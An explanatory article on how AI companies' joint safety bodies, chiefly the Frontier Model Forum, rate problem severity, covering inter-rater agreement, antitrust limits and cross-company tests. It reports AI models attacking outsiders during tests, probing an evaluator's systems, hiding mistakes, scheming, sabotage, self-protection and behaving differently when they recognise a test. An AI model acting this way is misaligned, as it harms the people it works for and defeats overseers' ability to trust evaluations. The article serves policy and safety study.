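# Joint safety bodies of AI companies and how their members agree on how serious a problem is

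## What a joint safety body does, and why its members disagree about severity

A joint safety body is a standing organisation in which competing companies work on safety problems they share. Airlines, nuclear plant operators and chemical makers have run such bodies for decades. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, formed their first, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and in 2026 several of them started planning a stronger one. Much of their shared work concerns alignment problems, which are tendencies of an AI system to act against what its developers or users intend. For example, an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might break into a computer system that nobody asked it to touch, or hide a mistake from the person it works for.

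Such faults rarely appear in only one company's models. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied why a model made by the AI company Anthropic had attacked outsiders during a test, and found similar results in other companies' models. Suppose three companies each notice the same fault. Each has its own logs and test results, which it does not show to the other two. Each would also be worse off if the fault counted as serious, because it might have to delay a release, add safeguards or answer awkward questions from customers.

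Staying silent about a problem is also risky. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry, but that competition rewards each developer for neglecting safety, since most of the damage would fall on others. If so, firms need some way to police each other or share what they know, and either way they have to agree on how serious a fault is.

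### Four kinds of body

Joint safety bodies differ in what they can do. In some, members only share what they have found, and nobody has to act on it. The Frontier Model Forum began largely as this kind of body. Other bodies write standards, such as common definitions, test methods or minimum practices, and leave each member to apply them.

Inspection goes further, with experts visiting a member to compare what it does with what it should do. When the experts come from other members, this is called peer review. Inspectors need standards to inspect against, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that existing regulations contain few substantive ones for AI companies. They mostly require a company to have some safety policy, so an auditor ends up checking the company against its own policy.

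A self-regulatory organisation can also punish members who break its rules, and it usually works under a government regulator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring one modelled on the US regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would still cover only its members. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that pure self-regulation has no legal power over a company that stays out, or over someone who modifies a freely downloadable model and runs it at home.

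One organisation can do several of these things. But the more it can do, the more serious the consequences of a severity rating, and the harder members will dispute it. A wrong rating misleads some readers if the body only shares information, but it could halt a product if the body can enforce rules.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

A loose step on the staircase of a block of flats could make someone fall and break a hip. Severity is how bad the harm is, or would be if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is. Likelihood is how often the harm happens, perhaps once in fifty thousand trips up the stairs. Risk combines the two. A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but easily could have, such as a tenant tripping and catching the rail.

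The landlord might keep a severity scale, a set of ordered levels with written criteria: level 1 for a bruise, level 2 for an injury that needs a doctor, level 3 for a hospital stay, and level 4 for a death. A threshold is the level at which a rating triggers a duty. If the threshold is level 3, the landlord must close the staircase the same day for any rating of level 3 or above.

The tenant's stumble falls below level 1 if raters judge what happened, but if they judge what could have happened, it is a level 3 and the staircase closes. Raters have to agree beforehand which of the two they are judging, and the issue comes up constantly with AI. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) classed the attack by Anthropic's model as serious although it did no real-world harm. UK AISI also describes a case in which a model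 ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own test systems, but did no damage and leaked nothing. A scale that counts only damage would put both events at the bottom.

### Measuring how far raters disagree

Say that companies A and B each look at the same 100 incidents and label every one serious or not serious.

| | B: serious | B: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
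| A: serious | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| A: not serious | 8 | 70 | 78 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

They gave the same label 80 times, so their raw agreement is 80%. That sounds good, but most incidents are not serious, and two raters who both say "not serious" most of the time will often match by luck. Inter-rater agreement is how far different people give the same case the same rating, beyond what chance would produce. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who introduced it in 1960:

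kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Company A rated 22% of the incidents "serious" and company B rated 18% "serious". If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "serious" for 0.22 × 0.18, or about 4%, of the incidents, and both "not serious" for 0.78 × 0.82, or about 64%. Chance agreement is therefore about 68%. Actual agreement was 80%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so the companies' agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. Kappa is no higher because, as the table shows, they agreed on only ten of the 30 incidents that at least one of them called serious.

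Raw agreement and kappa can differ even more in real data. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators sorted 300 records of AI incidents by the kind of response that followed. Their raw agreement was about 97% both for interventions by courts and police and for protections against conflicts of interest, but kappa was 0.91 for the first category and 0.17 for the second. Both annotators applied the conflict-of-interest label to just one record, and nine others received it from only one annotator. Catastrophic incidents are also rare, so raw agreement about which incidents are catastrophic will nearly always look excellent. The low kappa also calls for some caution because it rests on only ten records.

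Companies that rate on a scale of several levels can use a weighted kappa, which penalises a three-level disagreement more than a one-level disagreement. Groups with more than two raters often use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. Raters can score well on all of these measures and still be wrong. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education, in which annotators can agree closely on which pupils are engaged in a lesson and all overlook the quiet ones. Competing AI companies that train similar models in similar ways could easily share a blind spot like that.

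### Four sources of disagreement

A low kappa does not reveal its own cause, and the remedy depends on the cause.

Members often disagree because they have seen different evidence. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, the logs of what its models had done, for cases like four known break-ins. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found no other case as bad. No competitor could have run that search, and outsiders have far less evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' clear intentions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. Of the 24 public ones, 21 came from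 Anthropic's reports and three from OpenAI's, which may reflect little more than which company publishes most. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies never reported or never caught.

The remedy is to pool the evidence, which can greatly change which problems look most serious. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares security experts' ranking of the dangers in language-model software with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The experts ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) first, but it came twelfth in the incident record. They ranked misinformation thirteenth, and it came second in the record. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.20 between the two rankings, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. This suggests that a member judging from expertise and a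 member judging from logs will rank dangers differently. It does not prove the experts wrong, since incident records have gaps too.

Members can also look at the same evidence and mean different things by "serious". As of April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR grades how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An agent that skilfully covers its tracks while fixing a spreadsheet would get nothing on OpenAI's scale but a high grade on METR's. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that the field lacked standards for when and how to report such incidents, Gizmodo reported.

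Written criteria help members agree. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two people used a draft rulebook to label a sample of 156 service failures by cause, then discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. When they later relabelled 31 of the incidents as a check, their agreement (kappa) was 0.89. A joint safety body should expect lower agreement, because sorting failures by cause is probably easier than judging severity and the engineers in the study were not competitors.

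Members may also disagree because they tolerate different levels of risk. Two landlords can agree that a loose step will break one hip every ten years and still disagree about whether to close the staircase. More data or clearer wording will not settle that. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes a study in which three experts rated AI answers in a mental health setting. On severity of harm, only about 19% of the variation in a single expert's scores reflected real differences between the answers. The experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes, and their disagreement was systematic because they held different views of what an AI should be doing in such a conversation. People who differ in this way have to bargain or vote. For instance, one company might accept a lower threshold for reporting in return for more time to investigate before it reports.

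Such attitudes vary widely in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants development to slow down so that alignment work can keep up, whereas Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dismisses these worries as unscientific and regards safety as an engineering problem of finding root causes. The contrast comes from 商傳媒's *AI安全承諾成挑戰 產業巨頭對風險認知現分歧* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of an article in The Atlantic. The two men disagree about facts as well as tolerance.

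Members also disagree because their interests differ. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have certain safeguards in place before it continues developing a model with "critical" hacking abilities. In July 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that one of OpenAI's internal models looked very much as though it met that description. OpenAI decides whether to give its own models a "critical" rating, and it has an incentive not to, because the rating could delay development. A competitor has the opposite incentive, because it benefits when a rival pauses.

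Independent raters are an obvious but partial solution. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. None of the four could veto the public report, but each could have withdrawn before approving the release of any private information, without readers ever knowing. METR was also not fully independent, because it needs the companies to invite it back. It says that its need for good relations with them affected how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

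Commercial interests do not fully determine what people at AI companies say about risk. Senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement in July 2026 on pacing AI development, even though the industry was under what Fortune (2026) called enormous commercial pressure to keep building. But signing a general warning is easier than rating one's own product as dangerous.

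### How a body reaches a decision

Some disagreement will remain after all four remedies, and then the decision rule matters. Under unanimity, every member must vote for a rating, so the company with the most to lose can block it alone. Under consensus, a rating stands if no member maintains an objection, so a doubtful member can let it pass without endorsing it. (This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) covered a September 2026 post in which OpenAI called for a "better-informed consensus" on alignment research, by which it meant shared understanding rather than a voting rule.) A majority vote lets members overrule a holdout, but in a voluntary body the holdout may leave.

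The voting rule can greatly change the chance that a rating passes. If five members each have an independent 80% chance of supporting a "serious" rating, it passes about 33% of the time under unanimity (0.8⁵) and about 94% of the time under a simple majority. Under consensus, the chance is somewhere between 33% and 100%, depending on how many opponents care enough to hold out. The default outcome also matters. If a body treats a fault as serious unless every member agrees that it is not, a single worried company can keep the "serious" rating in place.

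Members can instead let a panel decide how serious a problem is and promise in advance to accept its rating. This takes the vote away from the members who would be affected by the result. Members then argue about who picks the panel and what information it gets to see.

### Why alignment problems are especially hard to rate

Few alignment problems have yet caused great harm, so raters have no long record of accidents to draw on and must judge what a behaviour might become. No agent in METR's 44 incidents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase its traces, and routine monitoring could have caught every incident. Yet METR also concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, though they could not have made it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change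 substantially within months. Two raters could accept all these findings and still give different ratings if one expects rapid progress and the other does not.

Test results are also shaky evidence, because some models recognise a test and behave differently in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its own tests reliable evidence of alignment. Later models may be even more sensitive to being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls tentative, in which one added line told the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell from 57% to 53%.

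Companies do not always publish the information a rater needs to judge severity. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to affect some real choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

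A model's test results may make its behavior look better or worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the correct purpose of the test and naming an incorrect one changed the results a lot, in opposite directions. So two companies could bring identical test scores to a joint safety body when one company's problem is worse in real use than in tests and the other's is less serious. To see the difference, they would have to pool records of real use, which companies are probably least willing to share.

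*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a more modest fix, an audit that ends in a restricted claim instead of a score. The auditor first checks whether a model behaves differently in tests and in deployment, then looks for signs that it recognises tests, and finally limits the safety claim to what those checks still support. The checks start with outward behaviour so that people without access to a company's internal systems can run them. Most members of a joint safety body are in that position when the model belongs to someone else.

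## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing findings among competitors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, listed three tasks for the first year: identifying good safety practices, supporting research, and building secure channels for companies and governments to tell each other about risks. The third task took the longest. Members did not sign a sharing agreement until March 2025, and it covers a narrower set of problems than the announcement suggested.

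### Who belongs to the Forum

Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees and oversee it through a board of their own representatives, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is tiny by its members' standards. Four of the six board members had "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. The founders had also promised an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds, but the Forum's governance summary mentions only the executive director, Chris Meserole, and the members' board.

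The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, which are allowed to lobby. When it launched, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) suggested that it might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, which Meserole cited before a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He declined to back specific measures but asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law.

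The Frontier Model Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. In the summer of 2026 it still had the same six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not belong, and neither does any startup or smaller company. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, are not members either.

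The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can build or deploy frontier models, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing their risks, and run safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release. The company must also commit to three years of funding. A frontier model is defined as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Several Chinese developers would probably meet the frontier-model requirement, since Meserole has put the US lead over foreign models at only four to six months.

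Gaps in membership limit what sharing can achieve. Even if all six members fix a flaw, it may remain in an equally capable model from a company that never heard about it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found no public evidence that Musk's company, then called xAI, systematically shared incident data with others in the industry.

### What members share, and what they may do with it

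The Forum tried out sharing on a small scale before it had an agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. Meanwhile the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what companies could exchange and what legal protection they needed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the result. Sharing is voluntary and only members take part. A finding has to fit one of three categories:

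- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Besides jailbreaks, the examples include data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
- *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share whom they suspect, how the attackers work and what technical traces they leave.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, hacking, or acting autonomously.

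Alignment problems don't fit neatly into this list. A model that hides its mistakes arguably has a flaw in its intended function, and one that breaks into outside computers during a test might fall under autonomy. But every example of a vulnerability involves a person attacking or tricking a model, and the agreement focuses on weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A company that noticed its model deceiving users would have to decide for itself whether the agreement covered the case.

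A company that receives a finding may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, lists nine permitted uses. The company may use the finding to detect threats, monitor for unusual behaviour and check its own systems for weaknesses. It may also use the finding in its model's safety training, safety evaluations and defences against known attacks, and for incident planning, internal safety policies and safety research. For example, a company that receives a jailbreak from a competitor can try it on its own model and train the model to resist it, but cannot use it to build a better product for customers.

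The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. In its public updates, it does not explain whether a recipient learns which company a finding came from, or who checks that recipients follow the limits on using it.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside the Forum. The Forum's May 2026 brief went further and credited the first year with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document names a flaw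 that one company fixed because of another's warning, or gives the number of findings shared.

### The exchange on copied models

In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, which gives the new model many of the same abilities at a much lower cost. AI companies often do this with their own models. Distillation is adversarial when an outsider does it in breach of the company's terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), which carried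 Bloomberg's story.

Copying is partly a safety problem. Meserole testified that a distilled model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that once someone releases such a model openly, anyone can misuse it. But the members also had money at stake. The Star's version cites an estimate by US officials that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit.

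It was unusually easy for competitors to agree that distillation was a serious problem because outsiders were causing it, several members were losing money, and calling it serious would not delay anyone's product. None of these conditions holds for an alignment problem in one member's own model, so the distillation exchange is little evidence of whether members would be as open about their own failures.

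Even this cooperation was limited. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that members took "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Identifying distillation takes information such as suspicious accounts and where their traffic comes from, but countering it might require companies to agree on whom to cut off or when to release a model, and such agreements worry antitrust lawyers much more.

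### What antitrust law lets competitors agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes two ways courts apply it. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, are illegal per se, meaning courts condemn them without considering whether they had any benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

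Sharing safety findings is usually defensible under the rule of reason. If one company sends another a jailbreak, the second can make its product safer, and both can still compete on price and release what they like. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, took a similar view of cybersecurity in 2014, when they said that antitrust law does not stop companies from legitimately warning each other about cyber threats.

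Some safety findings are riskier to share than others. A warning about what an unreleased model can do might also reveal how far its developer's research has got or when it plans a launch. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, raised a similar concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners early access to a model so that they could strengthen their cyber defences. It argued that the partners risked violating section 1 of the Sherman Act by exchanging sensitive information. Ten days after Bloomberg's report on distillation, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted a strong American AI industry but also wanted to make sure that companies followed the rules on information sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

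A joint decision to delay a product is much riskier legally. Suppose three companies agree that if any of them finds a level 3 fault, all three will hold back similar models until they have fixed it. This may be sensible for safety, but it is also an agreement among competitors to withhold products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat it as a restriction on output, which is normally illegal per se.

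Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an adequate defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and judges may not make exceptions for industries that consider it too dangerous. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any deal. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it would owe three times the plaintiffs' losses.

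The legal risk depends on how binding the arrangement is. Felstead considers a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work and notifies the other developers, which then pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a contract with each other. In a third version, each company signs separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an illegal agreement.

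This gives members of a joint safety body an incentive to avoid attaching consequences to their ratings, since a rating that requires no action carries the least legal risk. If a high rating obliges every member to delay a release, the rating starts to look like part of a deal to restrict output. A body with enforcement powers would face this difficulty more directly than the Forum does. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on one such body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

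### Existing and proposed legal protection

US law already offers some antitrust protection, but little of it suits urgent problems or joint delays. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act also covers AI safety research, but he would not rely on that argument. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, but according to Just Security, an answer often takes months.

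General guidance on cooperation between competitors has become scarcer. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on the subject. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidelines in February 2026. In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law could handle AI safety cooperation. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

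Members of both parties introduced the most detailed proposal for new protection, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. As Just Security explains, it would protect companies that share information about six kinds of AI security risk or coordinate a delay to reduce such a risk. The six include substantial losses in people's ability to oversee or switch off an AI system, so the bill would address some alignment problems that the Forum's agreement covers only vaguely.

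To qualify for the protection, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce a covered risk, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before taking part in a coordinated delay. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal, according to *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office that lists Google and Encode AI among the bill's supporters. Just Security's account of the bill is sympathetic, since its authors advised the bill's sponsors. If the bill became law, members of a joint safety body would have good reason to write down how they judged severity, because they might later have to convince a court that a delay was about safety.

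Critics suspect that the companies want antitrust protection for other reasons. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown as "moat-digging", a way of keeping competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

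A friendly statement from federal officials would not fully reassure a company's lawyers, because it cannot stop customers or state governments from suing. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September on a suit by private plaintiffs, which alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit concerns the alleged slowdown, not the Forum's exchange of findings.

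Antitrust law is probably not the only reason companies withhold findings. Just Security calls it a central factor but acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. A company that wants to keep an embarrassing fault private can cite legal risk, and outsiders can't easily tell whether that is the real reason.

### How the Forum judges severity

The Forum's May 2026 brief argues that people often confuse three activities, and that a system designed for one will do the others badly.

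| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Continuously | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who is involved | Companies, researchers and governments, all telling each other | A company notifying an authority | Mainly the affected company, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let the authority oversee safety | To contain the damage and recover |
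| Obligation | Voluntary | Usually a legal duty | Depends on the company's plans and the law |

Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. Engineers who shut it down and restore the records are responding to the incident. If the law requires the company to notify a regulator, that notice is an incident report. If the company tells competitors how the agent got past its restrictions, so that they can check their own agents, that is information sharing.

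Severity matters most for reporting, because a threshold determines which events a company must disclose. The Forum wants that threshold to be specific. If it is too low, serious reports may get lost among minor ones, and if it is vague, each company will interpret it differently. The Forum wants near misses and other lesser events to go through voluntary channels, where companies can learn from them without triggering a legal duty to report. It also wants the companies that would have to report to help write the definitions. These companies know the technology best, but they also benefit from a high threshold.

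The brief contains no severity scale, threshold or rule for settling disagreements, so each member that receives a finding apparently decides for itself how serious it is. This may be good enough for a jailbreak, because the recipient can try the prompt on its own model. It works less well for a problem such as deception, which may depend on how a model was trained and may not show up in a quick test. One member could then dismiss a warning that another takes seriously, and the published procedure would not require them to compare their reasons.

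In biology, the Forum's members have come closer to agreeing on when a danger becomes serious. The Forum's biosafety working group, which included outside experts, met every two months. In May 2025 it contributed to a paper on what the Forum calls an "emerging industry consensus" about a core threshold, the point at which a model's biological abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The threshold covers what a model could help a person do, not how the model itself behaves, and the word "may" leaves each company to decide whether to take these steps.

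The Forum's members have also helped fund research that produces evidence companies can compare. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that the founding members set up with philanthropists and the Forum now manages, supported the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Companies that run the test can discuss their results on the same scale, but they still have to decide what score is too high.

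*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, another Forum biology paper from March 2025, sorts test results into those that companies should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts, and those they should keep private. The tiers rank how sensitive the information is, though the title could be misread as referring to how serious the problem is. A severe problem might therefore be safe to publish, and a mild one could belong in the private tier if describing it would help an attacker.

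The Forum has published other papers on thresholds, including the June 2025 technical report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, which is part of a series on how companies can put their own safety frameworks into practice. As of late 2025 the Forum had four workstreams, on biology, cyber risks, AI security and safety frameworks, and none specifically on alignment problems.

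### What outsiders can check

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote that details of how members had implemented and used the sharing agreement were "unclear". The Forum has since published its two updates, which describe what kinds of material members share and how they may use it. The evidence that the agreement has made AI safer is the Forum's own statement, and outsiders still cannot see how many findings each company contributes, how often members disagree about them, or whether a warning has prevented any harm.

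The Forum defends secrecy by warning, in its May 2026 brief, that an exchange quickly loses value if members fear that sharing will lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. This is plausible, particularly for a company that has just found an embarrassing fault in its own model. Publishing a jailbreak could also help attackers before every company has had time to fix it.

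But this is a stronger reason to hide individual findings than to hide totals. The Forum could publish how many findings its members shared in a year and how many led to a fix, without naming any company. It could also retest a sample of shared jailbreaks after three months and report what fraction still worked on members' models. This would give good evidence of whether the warnings had any effect, without revealing the prompts.

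## How AI companies have judged particular problems together

AI companies have also judged particular problems together outside the Forum, and in several cases published their conclusions. The results range from a statement agreed word for word to separate assessments of the same attack that used different criteria.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Both companies used simulated scenarios to check whether the models would sabotage work, protect themselves, flatter users or assist with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI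 also tested for jailbreaks and made-up facts. The companies published their findings at the same time in August.

OpenAI and Anthropic both found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. Anthropic also judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported. This finding is more credible than the reverse would be, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to want it.

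VentureBeat lists o4-mini among the models that resisted jailbreaks, but Techzine lists it among those that cooperated more often with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Both can be right, because a jailbreak test measures whether a user can trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse, while a misuse test also detects a model that helps without being tricked. A company that ran only jailbreak tests would therefore have thought o4-mini safer than one that ran only misuse tests.

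Even clear numbers are hard to turn into severity ratings. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Whether the Claude models did worse depends on whether a missing answer is worse than a wrong one. A nurse checking a dose would probably prefer no answer to a wrong one, while someone writing a pub quiz might prefer a guess. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts the average rate of scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue some other aim, below 25% across the models. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so that rate gives little idea of how often the models would scheme in ordinary use.

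OpenAI said it was looking for "model propensities", the kinds of unwanted behaviour a model tends towards, and had not done full threat modelling, which would mean working out who could suffer what harm and how. Anthropic came closer to judging severity. It was not acutely worried about large-scale sabotage or loss of control from any of the models, but was somewhat concerned about misuse and flattery in every model except o3. Its researchers also warned that the science of alignment evaluations is "new and far from mature", eWeek reported.

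Neither company had to accept the other's judgement, and no release depended on the results because the models were already on sale. The companies did not agree on a common scale, and nobody can calculate a kappa from their two reports because that requires two raters to apply the same labels to the same cases. Each company had probably used some of its tests while developing its own models, which could make those models look better than a competitor's. In a repeat of the exercise, both companies could label the same few hundred transcripts on one severity scale before seeing each other's labels. This would take little work and would show how far they disagree.

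### An agreed statement about weaknesses in cryptography

Sixteen months later, on 5 December 2026, the same two companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, published a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography. They agreed on every word, except that each put its own name first. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Most such cryptography relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time, and a weakness is a way of solving one of these problems faster than experts thought possible.

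The companies told the US government before telling the public, and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They agreed that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Both also brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now as they had planned, and to switch critical systems earlier. They did not name the affected algorithms, and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret.

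Government agencies made their own assessments. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed, after a US briefing, that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The British agency saw no immediate threat either.

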